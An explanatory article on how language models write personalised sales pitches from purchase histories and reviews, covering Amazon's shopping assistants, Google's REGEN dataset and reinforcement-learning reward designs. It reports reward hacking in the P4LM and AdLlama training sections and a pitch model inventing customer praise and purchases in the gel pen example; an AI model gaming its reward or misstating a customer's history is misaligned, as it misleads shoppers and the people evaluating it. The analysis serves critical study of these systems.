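# Personalised sales pitches written by language models from purchase histories and reviews

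## What a personalised endorsement is and where shoppers meet it

A personalised endorsement, or pitch, is a text that recommends a product to one person and refers to that person's past behaviour. Online shops can now produce these texts by giving a language model the customer's purchase history, a time-ordered record of what the customer bought and the ratings and reviews they left. Amazon, North America's largest online retailer, shows them in its US store. Researchers at universities and retail companies had worked towards them for years before that.

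A short pitch might run as follows:

> You recently bought hiking boots for your children and have been looking at cold-weather sleeping bags. This four-person, all-season tent is warm and roomy enough for the whole family's next trip.

The wording is invented, but the example comes from Amazon, which used it to illustrate a feature named Help Me Decide. The pitch contains product claims (the tent sleeps four, suits all seasons and keeps people warm), which anyone can check against the manufacturer's specification. It also contains claims about the customer. The boots and the sleeping bags are in the shop's records, but the family trip is a guess, because the boots may have been a present for someone else's children. Finally, the pitch contains a stated reason why the product suits this customer: a family that hikes and expects cold nights needs a large, warm tent. A stated reason is faithful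 if it was a cause of the recommendation. If the shop picked the tent because it sells well and added the sentence about the boots afterwards, the reason would be unfaithful even if every fact in the pitch were right.

Such a text usually relies on two kinds of software. One is a recommender system, which predicts which items a user will want and ranks them. Many of these systems use collaborative filtering, which predicts a user's tastes from the behaviour of users with similar records. If many people who bought the same boots and sleeping bags as a customer later bought a certain tent, the system ranks that tent higher for the customer, even though it has no information about camping.

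In a common version of the method, every user and every item has an embedding, a list of numbers learned from past behaviour that places similar users or items close together. To score an item for a user, the software multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. With two-number lists, a user at (0.9, 0.2) and a tent at (0.8, 0.1) give 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, while an evening bag at (0.1, 0.9) gives 0.27, so the tent ranks higher. Real systems use far longer lists, and no entry carries a label such as "likes camping", so the software can rank the tent first without producing a reason that could be written as a sentence.

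The shop gives a language model the customer's record, the product details and an instruction, and the model writes the pitch. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next word, which lets it answer an instruction in fluent prose.

Personalisation can change the words, the product or both. Message tailoring changes the wording for each reader but keeps the same product, while item matching chooses a different product for each person. Amazon gives examples of both in its description of Rufus, its shopping assistant until May 2026. For message tailoring, a customer who has mentioned a golden retriever that sheds asks about a Roomba robot vacuum and gets an answer that stresses pet hair. For item matching, a parent of sports-loving sons aged five and eight asks for gift ideas and gets books about athletes and sports-themed video games. The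 tent pitch combines the two, which makes it harder to measure what such pitches achieve. If sales rise, the increase may be due entirely to a better-suited product rather than the wording.

### From fixed lines to text for one reader

Online shops explained their recommendations long before they had language models. They used fixed lines, such as "customers who bought this also bought", or templates with a blank to fill. *J-Recs* (Park, Kan and colleagues, 2020) quotes a template that begins "your neighbors' rating for this item is", where the neighbours are users with similar records. Some early systems listed a product's attributes and showed everybody the same list, according to *Self-Supervised Bot Play for Conversational Recommendation with Justifications* (2021).

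These lines inform shoppers but do not try to sell. *Let me convince you to buy my product* (Munigala, Tamilselvam and Sankaran, 2017) describes a system built at IBM Research that was meant to sell. It took a plain description of a fashion item, found the most similar slogan, film line or quotation in a collection, swapped words between the two and inserted adjectives such as "dazzling". One result was "Think gleaming pink but don't match it". The paper gives sample outputs but reports no test on shoppers. The text did not depend on who was reading, although the paper mentions that human salespeople personalise what they emphasise.

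Customer reviews were a better source because people say in them what they liked about a product, but most of a review is still useless as a reason to buy. In *Justifying Recommendations using Distantly-Labeled Reviews and Fine-Grained Aspects*, Ni, Li and McAuley (2019) tried to extract the usable parts, such as "The food portions were huge." They split reviews from Yelp, a site where people rate restaurants and other businesses, into clause-length segments. They discarded segments that were too long or too short, and any with first-person or third-person pronouns, such as "I love this little stand!" Two expert annotators then judged the remaining segments in a sample and accepted 24.8% as good justifications.

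The researchers trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on the whole Yelp collection and on Amazon clothing reviews. On test segments, 80% of those it accepted were good, compared with about a third for a classifier that looked only for positive sentiment, so praising something is evidently different from giving a reason to choose it. To make the result personal, the researchers listed the aspects each user had mentioned before, such as price or stitching, and trained models to predict the justification that would fit a given user and item. Conference slides by Ni and colleagues give an example of the lines they wanted: "Machine washable, all natural fabrics, true to size". The customer's past reviews influence which aspects appear, but the line doesn't mention those reviews.

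Park and colleagues, working at Carnegie Mellon University and Amazon, brought the past into the sentence. J-Recs starts from a product that some other system has already recommended and looks for attributes that link it to products the user bought or rated highly. It scores each attribute *a* of the recommended product *r* as

R(a) = Σᵢ Pr(a | qᵢ, r) · Pr(qᵢ | r)

where the sum runs over the products *qᵢ* that the user liked. The first factor measures how closely the attribute is tied to both the liked product and the recommended one. The second measures how relevant the liked product is in the first place, so that an old purchase of batteries counts for little when the recommendation is a film. The program estimates both factors with a random walk across a network of products and attributes, counting how often the walk reaches each point. It adds a bonus for variety, and custom rules turn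 the winning attributes into text, for instance "This movie has the same director as another movie that you watched recently". On real data J-Recs matched users' preferences up to 20% more accurately than earlier methods.

Choosing the product and finding the reason are deliberately separate steps, because a method that ignores how the recommender works can be used with any recommender. *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias* (2023) places itself in a line of review-based work, including that of Ni and colleagues, that also treats the recommender as a black box. Such a justification can tell a customer something true and useful about a product, but it isn't evidence of why the product was shown.

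Large language models made the rules and sentence patterns unnecessary. In *Retrieval-Augmented Recommendation Explanation Generation with Hierarchical Aggregation* (2025), the model receives a profile of the user, a profile of the item and a handful of relevant reviews, and writes an explanation in free text. In one Amazon example, the two profiles showed little more than a taste for romance, and the explanation drew "intense moments" and "satisfying endings" from the retrieved reviews. Those details describe what appeals to users with similar interests, so the method follows the logic of collaborative filtering, and the customer reads a description of their own taste that comes partly from other people. Researchers have since built datasets for training models on this task, including REGEN, which adds written endorsements to Amazon purchase records.

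### Titles, picks and assistants in real shops

By 2019, Alibaba was already using a system called KOBE to write personalised product descriptions on Taobao, its Chinese marketplace. *Towards Knowledge-Based Personalized Product Description Generation in E-commerce* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2019) describes the system, which they trained on about 2.1 million pairs of product titles and descriptions. Alibaba assigned shoppers to interest groups based on their browsing and buying, and KOBE wrote descriptions for each group. It described a wooden children's desk as solid, durable and safe for the "housewife" group, and as a computer desk with a multifunctional storage design for the "geek" group.

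KOBE is a pure case of message tailoring, with 24 categories of reader. It also shows that tailoring can change what a description claims about a product, such as whether a desk is for children or for computer use. A classifier could identify the intended group from 86% of the texts when the model received both the reader's category and the product aspect to stress, against 72% without them. Human judges rated KOBE's overall quality at 3.80 out of 5, against 3.67 for a version without personalisation or outside knowledge. These tests assess the text, and the paper gives no sales figures.

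Amazon announced its own version for individual shoppers in September 2024. A language model edits product titles based on a shopper's preferences, searches, browsing and purchases. In Amazon's example, when a customer who regularly searches for gluten-free products looks for cereal, the model moves "gluten-free" to a prominent position, even if the seller had put it at the end of the title. Amazon also changed the headings above rows of products, from "More like this" to lines such as "Gift boxes in time for Mother's Day". A second language model, the evaluator, checks the output and flags text that is "too generic or fails to highlight key features", as Amazon's director of personalisation, Mihir Bhanot, put it. These criteria concern relevance, and although Amazon also promises more accurate descriptions, it does not explain how the evaluator would recognise a false one. An edited title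 is not strictly a personalised endorsement, because it does not mention the searches behind it, and a shopper has no obvious way of noticing the edit.

Amazon launched Help Me Decide in October 2025. Its button appears after a shopper has looked at several similar products without buying. Tapping it brings up a single recommendation, with the option to see a cheaper and a more expensive alternative. An accompanying explanation highlights features, cites other customers' reviews and describes how the product fits the shopper's earlier purchases and preferences. Amazon says language models infer the shopper's needs from their history and then match those needs with product details. If that is accurate, the history helps to choose the product as well as to explain it, and the stated reason could be the actual reason for the choice. Amazon's description is too general to show whether it is.

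The widest channel for personalised endorsements is the shopping assistant. Amazon introduced Rufus in February 2024 and gave it a memory of each customer's account in November 2025. On 13 May 2026 it merged Rufus with its voice assistant, Alexa+, to form Alexa for Shopping. Shoppers had to click an icon to reach Rufus, but the new assistant answers by default in the main search bar, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). It also draws on more than purchases, since what a customer tells an Echo speaker at home informs recommendations in the shop, and vice versa. Customers can ask what the assistant has stored about them and update it. Some product pages now have a button labelled "Why you might like this", which opens an explanation of why the item may suit that shopper's preferences. This feature and Help Me Decide are the closest to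 the tent pitch of anything Amazon has described publicly.

By late October 2026, more than 400 million customers had used Alexa for Shopping within twelve months, and interactions had grown 570% in a year. Constantin (2026) reported these figures from Amazon's results in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse*. The twelve months began well before the May launch, so the count presumably includes people who used Rufus. It also includes people who used the assistant for any purpose, such as tracking a parcel. Amazon has not published how many shoppers read an endorsement that cites their own purchases.

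Amazon is still expanding availability. It opened a test version to selected customers in the United Arab Emirates in September 2026 and promised fuller personalisation there later. On 6 November, Tate (2026) reported an invitation-only text-message service in the US in *You'll soon be able to text Alexa to shop on Amazon*. On 12 November, Blake (2026) reported the Canadian launch in *Amazon Launches Alexa for Shopping in Canada*.

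Competition may come from general assistants that work across many shops, such as Meta's agent, Muse. Meta says shopping is already Muse's most common use. Amazon blocked Muse from its site in September 2026. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, argues that few people shop through outside agents because the experience is still poor, and that Amazon's assistant has an advantage because it already has the customer's purchase history, address and payment details.

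### Help with choosing, from the party that sells

Amazon justifies personalised endorsements by the size of its catalogue. It says a physical shop might stock five to ten coffee makers, while its own store has many more, and comparing them takes time. A short explanation tied to what the customer already owns could save much of that time and lead to a better fit, for example by telling someone with a shedding dog how well a vacuum picks up hair.

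The company's figures are consistent with that account but do not prove it. Jassy said that US customers who use the assistant spend 50% more per order than those who do not, and Amazon earlier reported that Rufus users were over 60% more likely to buy during a shopping trip. People who consult a shopping assistant may already have been closer to buying, or planning a larger purchase. Higher spending also measures the benefit to the seller. Returns, regrets and hours saved would be better measures of the benefit to customers, but Amazon did not report them alongside these figures.

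The worry is that the text sounds like advice but comes from a seller. In Amazon's launch announcement, Rajiv Mehta, who runs conversational shopping at the company, compared the assistant to "an expert personal shopper who already knows you". A personal shopper paid by the customer has a duty to the customer, whereas Amazon earns money when the customer buys. Since March 2026 it has also charged advertisers for clicks on sponsored prompts in the assistant, as the advertising trade site PPC Land (2026) reported. Research on justifications has also aimed, from early on, both to help users and to persuade them. Park and colleagues list greater persuasiveness among the benefits of a justification, alongside user satisfaction and more accurate decisions, as though the three always went together. But a good explanation can persuade a shopper to buy a product that suits them poorly.

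In a 2026 survey of US shoppers by the research firm Alchemer, reported by Digital Commerce 360, 35.4% trusted AI shopping recommendations completely or mostly and 22.2% did not trust them at all. Only 16.5% worried that the technology would steer them towards products retailers wanted to sell. A larger share, over 46%, said in a separate survey of 1,081 online shoppers by Digital Commerce 360 and Bizrate Insights that retailers did not make clear how they used personal data.

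## How purchases and reviews become a sales pitch

Amazon describes its personalised endorsements only in outline, but researchers at Google have published their full method for generating a similar kind of text. Their project, REGEN (Reviews Enhanced with GEnerative Narratives), takes the reviews of real Amazon customers and adds the pitch that a shop might have sent each of them before a purchase. Google built it as a dataset for training and testing other models, not as a shop feature. Sayana, Vasudeva and colleagues (2024) published the first version and its prompts. Su, Pine and colleagues (2025) describe the later version in *REGEN* and test two systems trained on it.

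### From reviews to a pitch

The data come from a 2018 collection of more than 233 million Amazon reviews, which Ni, Li and McAuley released with their work on justifications. Each review has a date, a star rating and a text, and comes with the product's title, description, category and price. The Google researchers group the reviews by customer and sort them by time, which gives one sequence per person. They use the office products part of the collection, which has 89,489 customers and 27,887 products, and the clothing, shoes and jewellery part, which has almost 1.17 million customers and 376,847 products. The average sequence has about eight items for office products and nine for clothing.

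A purchase appears in the sequence only if the customer reviewed it, so someone who bought thirty things and reviewed eight has a record of eight. A shop that keeps every order has more complete purchase histories than REGEN does.

The researchers give each sequence to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a fast Google language model from 2024 that can process a very long text at once. The prompt contains an instruction, then every product and review in the customer's history, then the format for the answer. Gemini writes a one-sentence purchase reason and a longer explanation of the purchase. It also writes a brief and a detailed summary of the customer, a profile of a few words (such as "Fashionable and practical woman") and a product endorsement.

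For the endorsement, the researchers tell Gemini to act as a customer engagement specialist at Amazon and to "generate a sales pitch". They also forbid it to quote the customer's reviews, so it paraphrases them. A pitch for a heavy-duty Sharpie marker contains the line "You've consistently given 5-star reviews, praising the sharp tips". A paraphrase reads more smoothly than a quotation, but it can also make the reviews sound more favourable than they were.

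Gemini is given every review when it writes the purchase reasons and summaries. One customer's remark that a tote bag was smaller than expected, for example, appears in the explanation of that purchase. For the endorsement, the researchers withhold the review of the endorsed product, because a shop cannot know what a customer will write about a product it is still trying to sell. Otherwise, Gemini could have included the customer's verdict in the pitch, and a model trained on such pitches would have learned to rely on information that no shop has before the sale.

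Because Gemini isn't shown the review, it writes an equally enthusiastic pitch whether the customer went on to give the product one star or five. These examples therefore don't train a model to advise against a purchase.

### Getting the history into a model

Anyone training a model on REGEN, or running something similar in a shop, has to decide what form the purchase history should take. The simplest is text. Su and colleagues list past purchases in order, giving each product's title, category, description and price, followed by the customer's rating and review. This gives the model exact details it can mention, such as the width of a pen tip. The drawback is length, since every extra word takes computing time and the model can miss a useful remark among the product descriptions.

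The alternative is to use the recommender system's embeddings, which engineers can train a language model to accept in place of words. Embeddings are compact, and they reflect what people with similar records went on to buy, which the customer's own text does not. But they are lists of numbers that the model has to learn to turn into prose, and small details, such as a reviewer's remark that an ink smudged, are easily lost. Sayana and colleagues describe both kinds of input.

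A written profile is a compromise between the two. *GRAVITY* (2025) presents a method that turns a person's reviews and basic demographic information into a profile covering demographics, interests, values and personality. A model then rewrites the ordinary product description to suit the profile. The profile is short and a person can read it, but much of it is guesswork, because product reviews give only indirect evidence of someone's values and personality.

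### Two designs and what their scores mean

Su and colleagues tested two ways of producing a recommendation with its pitch. In one, a recommender system called FLARE chooses the product and a language model writes the pitch. FLARE gives each product a single embedding that combines numbers learned from customers' behaviour with numbers computed from the product's title and description. The researchers train it by hiding products in customers' histories and having it fill the gaps. Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, then writes the pitch using the chosen product's name and the customer's history as text. It doesn't receive the calculation that selected the product. Sayana and Pham (2025), in a Google blog post also called *REGEN*, say this division of labour is common in working systems.

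The other design, LUMEN, uses one model, again Gemma 2B, for both jobs. A language model writes by choosing tokens, which are words or parts of words, one at a time from a fixed vocabulary. The researchers added a second vocabulary in which every product is a single token. When a product should appear, LUMEN switches to the product vocabulary and picks one, then switches back to words and writes the endorsement.

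In both designs, the models learned to imitate Gemini's pitches, and the training did not reward clicks or sales. For the test, the researchers held back each customer's last purchase and compared the systems' output with that product and with Gemini's pitch for it. In some runs, the systems also received a short correction, such as "I'd prefer a black one" from a customer who had been offered a red pen.

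| Endorsements, office products | Recall@10 | BLEU | ROUGE | Semantic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE + Gemma | 0.124 | 16.77 | 31.2 | 0.927 |
| LUMEN | 0.100 | 5.34 | 19.9 | 0.742 |
| FLARE + Gemma, with corrections | 0.140 | 16.19 | 30.7 | 0.929 |
| LUMEN, with corrections | 0.124 | 5.61 | 20.0 | 0.747 |

Recall@10 is the share of tests in which the system's top ten included the product the customer bought next. BLEU and ROUGE measure how many words and short phrases a pitch shares with Gemini's. Semantic similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two texts' embeddings *a* and *b*, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which approaches 1 as the meanings converge. All three text scores measure resemblance to Gemini's pitch, so a false claim that Gemini also made would raise them.

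LUMEN scored much worse than Gemma as a writer, but the two had different tasks. LUMEN had to choose the product itself, and when it chose wrongly, it described a different product from the one in Gemini's pitch. Su and colleagues gave Gemma the product that the customer had actually bought, even where FLARE would have chosen a different one. FLARE had the right product in its top ten in only 12.4% of tests, so a shop using FLARE and Gemma together would usually have promoted something else. The researchers therefore treat the scores for FLARE and Gemma as an upper bound.

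The scores for customer summaries support this explanation. A summary depends mostly on the customer and hardly at all on the next product, and LUMEN's summaries came close, with a semantic similarity of 0.849 against 0.87.

A wrong product does more damage to an endorsement because every part of the text depends on it, from the features to the link with earlier purchases. Neither design includes a step where the model can judge the chosen product unsuitable for the customer. The model therefore gives reasons for a poor choice that sound as good as those for a sensible one.

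### The gel pen refill

Su and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example from LUMEN. The customer's history lists a copyholder, binder clips, a TI-84 Plus graphing calculator and a refill for a Pentel EnerGel gel pen with a 0.7 mm needle tip. The customer's next purchase was another EnerGel refill, in red, with a 0.5 mm needle tip.

Without a correction, LUMEN chose a red EnerGel refill with a 1.0 mm metal tip, which is the right brand and kind of product but the wrong width. The pitch was then for a different product, a retractable EnerGel Deluxe pen with "a larger 0.7mm needle tip for even more precise writing". But the customer already had that width, and a larger tip draws a thicker line.

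After the correction "0.5mm, not 0.7mm", LUMEN chose exactly the right refill. The new pitch mentioned the 0.5 mm tip, and Su and colleagues comment that it "directly addresses the user's specific need". But it advertised retractable pens instead of refills and described the finer tip as "a smaller, more portable size". It also included claims that the customer had praised the pens' comfortable grip and had bought several EnerGel pens and refills, though the printed history contains one refill and no pens.

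Gemini's pitch for the same purchase, which served as the model answer, named the right product and mentioned all four earlier purchases. But it treated the customer's approval of a graphing calculator as a sign of a taste for "high-quality, reliable writing instruments". It also treated the copyholder and binder clips as evidence of a well-organised workspace, which is possible, though binder clips are weak evidence for it. A model trained on such answers also learns to draw conclusions about the customer from every item on the list.

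Sayana and Pham think LUMEN's main strength is that its text fits the product it has chosen. The gel pen example suggests otherwise, and so does the paper's only other example, in which LUMEN correctly chose a large chisel-tip Sharpie but gave it the model number of a fine marker the customer already owned. Two examples cannot show how common such errors are, but the researchers chose these two to illustrate the system at work.

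Gemini, rather than a customer, wrote the correction, after the researchers had shown it both the earlier product and the one the customer bought next. They did this only for consecutive purchases that shared at least four levels of Amazon's product categories, about 17.6% of pairs in office products. Such a correction points directly to the customer's next purchase, so some improvement in recall was to be expected. FLARE's recall rose from 12.4% to 14.0% for office products, and from 12.6% to 13.6% for clothing. A real shopper may be vaguer, or may not know details such as the width of a pen tip.

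### A language model marks the pitches

Su and colleagues checked the quality of Gemini's texts with an auto-rater, a language model that scores another model's output. They used Gemini Pro, a larger model from the same family as the one that wrote the texts. It scored each endorsement from 1 to 7 on veracity, personalisation and persuasiveness. For veracity, it checked the purchase history for evidence and contradictions. Personalisation meant relying on what the customer had written instead of on product descriptions or general assumptions. The researchers defined persuasiveness as the writing model's ability to "act as a skilled salesperson" and promote the product effectively to that user.

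A language model can score the same text differently each time, so the researchers had each text rated seven times. If more than half the ratings agreed, they used that rating as the score. Otherwise they took the average and rounded it down. For example, ratings of 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5 have no majority and average 3.86, so the score is 3. In the first version of REGEN, Sayana and colleagues had collected ten to fifteen ratings per text.

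About 35% of the endorsements scored 3 on persuasiveness, which is below the middle of the scale. Su and colleagues link these scores to low personalisation, which they attribute to customers whose latest product was unlike their earlier purchases. If someone has only bought printer paper, for example, their history contains little that would help sell them a desk lamp. The researchers conclude that, for some customers, popular behaviour influenced the texts more than the customer's own history did.

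Many histories also contain little information to begin with. Sayana and colleagues found that 34% of office customers and 28% of clothing customers had histories of below-average richness. Given such a history, a model can write a general advertisement or infer too much about a customer's personality from a few purchases, as Gemini did with the binder clips.

Repeating a rating evens out random variation, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias in the auto-rater. If Gemini Pro tends to overrate Gemini Flash's writing style, all seven ratings will share that bias. Su and colleagues checked whether scores were too high by pairing corrections with the wrong customer's history and product, and high scores became much rarer. This was a sensible test, but they ran it on the corrections and not on the endorsements.

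No people judged the texts. Su and colleagues accept that human evaluation of the corrections would be useful, but argue that reliable human judgements of such subjective texts are hard to collect on a large scale and that the dataset is valuable without them. That is reasonable for a training set, but it leaves a large gap in the evidence on persuasiveness, because the score reflects one language model's criteria for good salesmanship and no shopper read a pitch and decided whether to buy.

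### What newer models do with a long history

REGEN's models date from 2024 and 2025, and Gemma 2B was small even then. A current model would probably not confuse a refill with a pen. Several studies from 2026 have tested stronger models on real shopping records, although those models are no longer the newest either. By November, *JARVIS-Bench* (2026) was testing Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra as personal assistants, using records from the daily lives of 42 people.

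Of REGEN's successors, *MemoryCD* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has the most similar data. It also uses Amazon reviews, but keeps only customers with long histories. The minimum ranges from 50 to 1,000 items, depending on the product category. Models including GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 read a customer's history, then predict the star rating for another product, rank several products by likely interest, and write the title and text of the customer's review.

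More capable models were clearly better at predicting customers' choices but hardly better at imitating their reviews. On electronics, the smallest version of GPT-5 missed the true rating by 0.435 stars on average and the full version by 0.289. On a ranking score with a maximum of 1, the smallest version scored 0.357 and the full version 0.604. The imitation reviews' ROUGE scores, which measure overlap with the real text on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.108 for the smallest version, 0.132 for the middle one and 0.123 for the full one. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the closest imitations, at 0.161, although it was worse than GPT-5 at predicting ratings.

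This is only indirect evidence about pitches, because imitating a customer's review is a different task from addressing the customer, and a good review can share few words with the original. Still, it suggests that a model's skill at predicting what someone will like is a poor guide to how well it can write for that person.

Zhang and colleagues also tested which purchases are useful to a model. When GPT-5 predicted customers' ratings for home and kitchen products, their electronics reviews cut its average error from 0.43 to 0.30 stars. The same customers' book reviews made little difference. A shop could therefore get worse results by putting everything it knows about a customer into the prompt.

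Other researchers disagree about how much of the record to keep. *MemRerank* (2026) reports that pasting the raw purchase history into a prompt is often ineffective, because the history is long and much of it is irrelevant. The researchers trained a model to condense the history into a short statement of preferences, which worked at least as well as much longer records for ranking 100 candidate products. In *BehaviorMem*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) found the raw record harder to improve on. They gave models the browsing and purchase logs of 1,194 Taobao shoppers from February 2023 to June 2026, and asked them to pick from a list the product categories each shopper would turn to next. A quarter of the categories on each list were correct, so random guessing would find 25% of the correct ones.

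When Qwen3.7-Plus, a 2026 Alibaba model, read a shopper's recent raw history, it found 69.4% of the correct categories in areas where the shopper was already active. With Wang and colleagues' condensed record, it found 65.0%, but the record took up about 2,000 tokens instead of 7,300, which matters to a shop with millions of customers.

The two findings are easier to reconcile if we consider each task separately. Wang and colleagues also tried their method on the MemoryCD data with another Qwen model. The condensed record ranked products better, putting the right one in the top ten 61.6% of the time against 56.7% for the raw history, but the raw history gave more accurate star ratings. A summary seems to help a model pick out one product, but a pitch also needs the full record, because a summary may leave out the exact purchases and remarks that the pitch could mention.

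All these methods did much worse in areas where the shopper had little or no history. Qwen3.7-Plus found only 48.4% of the correct categories there from the raw history and 48.3% from the condensed record, though both results are well above chance. Pitches often depend on inferring what a shopper might want in such areas. The record can show that someone bought binder clips, but the model has to guess whether they would welcome a filing cabinet.

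Choosing between similar products is even harder. *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 5,648 shopping sessions from a video platform with a built-in shop. In each session, the customer looked at about 14 products and bought one of them within half an hour. The models had to identify the purchase from a search query and up to 60 earlier records. When the query was vague, such as "campus ootd" (outfit of the day), GPT-5.2 was right 23.8% of the time without the history and 25.6% with it. For specific queries, the history raised its score from 33.4% to 37.4%.

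When the researchers replaced the products the customer had considered with random ones, GPT-5.2 succeeded 95.9% of the time even on vague queries. It could easily identify the kind of product the customer wanted, but it had trouble explaining why the customer would prefer one shirt to another they had also looked at. A lack of information in the records did not cause this difficulty, because a customer's own history helped more than a shuffled one.

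Yang and colleagues also had the models list the preferences they found in each history, with supporting records. Three of the tested models then scored these lists, and the scores remained limited even when the query was specific. In a pitch, those preferences would be the stated reasons.

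## Training the text to appeal, win clicks and sell

The REGEN models learned by imitation. The alternative is to score each text and train the model to raise the score. In this form of reinforcement learning, the model writes a pitch, a second program called a reward model scores it, and the training software adjusts the first model so that high-scoring wording becomes more likely. After many rounds, the model produces pitches that score well, so the result depends on what the score measures. The score can be based on another language model's assessments, real people's clicks or simulated customers' choices.

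### Four rewards for a film pitch

*Factual and Personalized Recommendations using Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* (Jeong, Chow and colleagues, 2023) describes P4LM, a Google model trained to write film pitches for individual users. The training used MovieLens, a public collection of ratings of 62,423 films by 162,541 people, so P4LM works from ratings, not purchases. For each pitch, it receives a description of the film and embeddings of the film and the user, but no list of what the user watched.

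A larger Google model, PaLM2-L, wrote most of the training material. It described the films' plots and drew up a ten-point profile of each user from up to five films they had liked and five they had not. It also wrote example pitches, which P4LM imitated before the reinforcement learning began. The researchers then scored P4LM's own pitches with four rewards:

- Precision is an entailment score, the estimated probability that the pitch follows from the film's description. It comes from a classifier trained to judge whether one text follows from another.
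- Appeal measures how convincing the pitch is. A language model compared pairs of pitches and chose the more convincing one, and a reward model learned to predict its choices.
- Personalisation measures how well the pitch suits the user. A language model rewrote existing pitches for particular users and judged which of two pitches was more personalised, and a reward model learned from these pairs.
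- Preference relevance measures how close the pitch is in meaning to the parts of the user's written profile that bear on the film. It is an average cosine similarity between embeddings.

To turn comparisons into scores for appeal and personalisation, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for contests between two options. If *s* is the score, *w* the winning text and *l* the losing one, the probability that the judge prefers *w* is

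P(w beats l) = exp(s(w)) / [exp(s(w)) + exp(s(l))]

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen by the judge. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring text a probability of 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Only differences between scores matter, so a negative score isn't bad in itself. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probabilities to the choices the judge made. The paper prints the losing text in the numerator of this formula by mistake, but its training formula has the two texts in the right order.

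The researchers tried many combinations of weights and settled on this total:

reward = 2.0 × precision + 0.1 × appeal + 1.0 × personalisation + 1.0 × preference relevance

They also subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

penalty = β × log(P_new / P_old)

P_new is the probability that the model in training would write the pitch, P_old is the probability that the original model would have written it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a pitch ten times as likely, the logarithm is 2.3 and the penalty lowers the pitch's reward by 2.3β. Strange wording that the original model would almost never have produced therefore needs a much higher reward to outweigh the penalty.

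A weighted total lets a high score on one quality make up for a low score on another. Suppose a shop used the same weights to score two pitches for the family tent from the earlier example. One pitch reads "A four-person tent for all seasons, with room for the whole family", which matches the product description. The other reads "The warmest family tent you can buy, made for the cold nights your children love", although the description doesn't compare the tent with others. The scores below are invented.

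| Reward | Weight | Accurate pitch | Less accurate pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 2.0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Appeal | 0.1 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Personalisation | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.60 |
| Preference relevance | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Weighted total | | 3.20 | 3.75 |

The less accurate pitch wins by 0.55, even though precision has the largest weight, and training would make such pitches more common.

### Higher scores and worse pitches

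Jeong and colleagues scored pitches for 200 pairs of users and films. P4LM reached 0.71 on precision, against 0.57 for PaLM2-L prompted for the same qualities and 0.54 for a model trained only to imitate the example pitches. It also scored higher on personalisation and appeal, and slightly lower on preference relevance. But the scores came from the same reward models used to train it, so although they confirm that the training worked as designed, they don't show that the pitches got better.

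A more revealing test used four versions of the model, each trained on a single reward. For this test, the researchers also hired 100 people to read the film's plot, the user's profile and the pitch. They rated each pitch from 1 to 5 on how fully the plot supported it, how well it suited the profile, and how fluent and convincing it sounded.

| Trained only on | Precision: model | Precision: people | Personalisation: model | Personalisation: people | Appeal: model | Appeal: people |
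|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.76 | 4.18 | −11.23 | 3.92 | −0.64 | 4.36 |
| Personalisation | 0.47 | 4.33 | −0.77 | 3.96 | 8.62 | 4.05 |
| Appeal | 0.52 | 4.53 | −6.40 | 3.94 | 6.05 | 4.43 |
| Preference relevance | 0.50 | 4.44 | −10.61 | 3.93 | 0.72 | 4.39 |

Training on personalisation alone produced the pitches that the reward models scored highest for appeal (8.62) and lowest for accuracy (0.47). They scored higher for appeal than even the pitches from the version trained on appeal. Jeong and colleagues suggest that text tailored to a person may be appealing in itself. But the language model that wrote the personalised examples was told to take a pitch and "immensely improve it to be more convincing to the user". The personalisation score may therefore reflect how persuasive a pitch is as well as how well it fits the user.

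People disagreed with the reward model's scores. They gave the version trained on personalisation the lowest rating for appeal, 4.05. They also saw almost no difference in personalisation between the four versions, rating them from 3.92 to 3.96, although the reward model's scores were more than ten points apart.

The model's scores and the human ratings also conflict on precision. The version trained on entailment had the highest precision by the model's score, 0.76, but the lowest from human raters, 4.18. Jeong and colleagues take this as a sign of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the measure instead of improving what it was meant to measure.

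Reward hacking can arise from training alone, without any intent to cheat. A reward model learns from a limited set of texts, so it rates some unfamiliar texts too high and others too low. During training, the language model tries many wordings, and those that the reward model overrates are among the top scorers. Training then makes these wordings more likely, so errors that were rare at the start can become common. When the reward is an entailment score, copying the source is an easy way to score well. P4LM's pitch for *Frozen* repeats the plot at length, and its pitch for *X-Men Origins: Wolverine* gives away the ending.

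The raters could also have been wrong. They gave the version trained on appeal the highest marks for both appeal and precision, so its convincing style may have made its claims look better supported than they were. Neither explanation is reassuring for a shop, because either the automatic score missed errors that people noticed or people were poor at checking persuasive text.

### Clicks as the reward

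Well before the current language models, advertising researchers were using reinforcement learning to raise click-through rates (the share of people shown a message who click on it). The survey *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023) describes reinforcement learning as a widely used approach. One method from 2020 learned to rewrite ads by training on pairs of texts whose click-through rates differed by more than 10%.

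Meta has since applied the idea at a much larger scale. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. The researchers trained its reward model on about 7 million pairs of human-written ads. The ads in each pair had the same image and target audience but different text. The text with the higher click-through rate counted as the winner, and the researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn these results into scores.

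The reward model picked the winner in about 57% of new pairs, where guessing would give 50%. That is a weak signal, and the researchers soon ran into reward hacking. Training kept raising the score, but after a certain point the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. To counter this, they used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgements to choose a suitable version of the model from the training run. They also penalised long texts, which the model had tended to produce.

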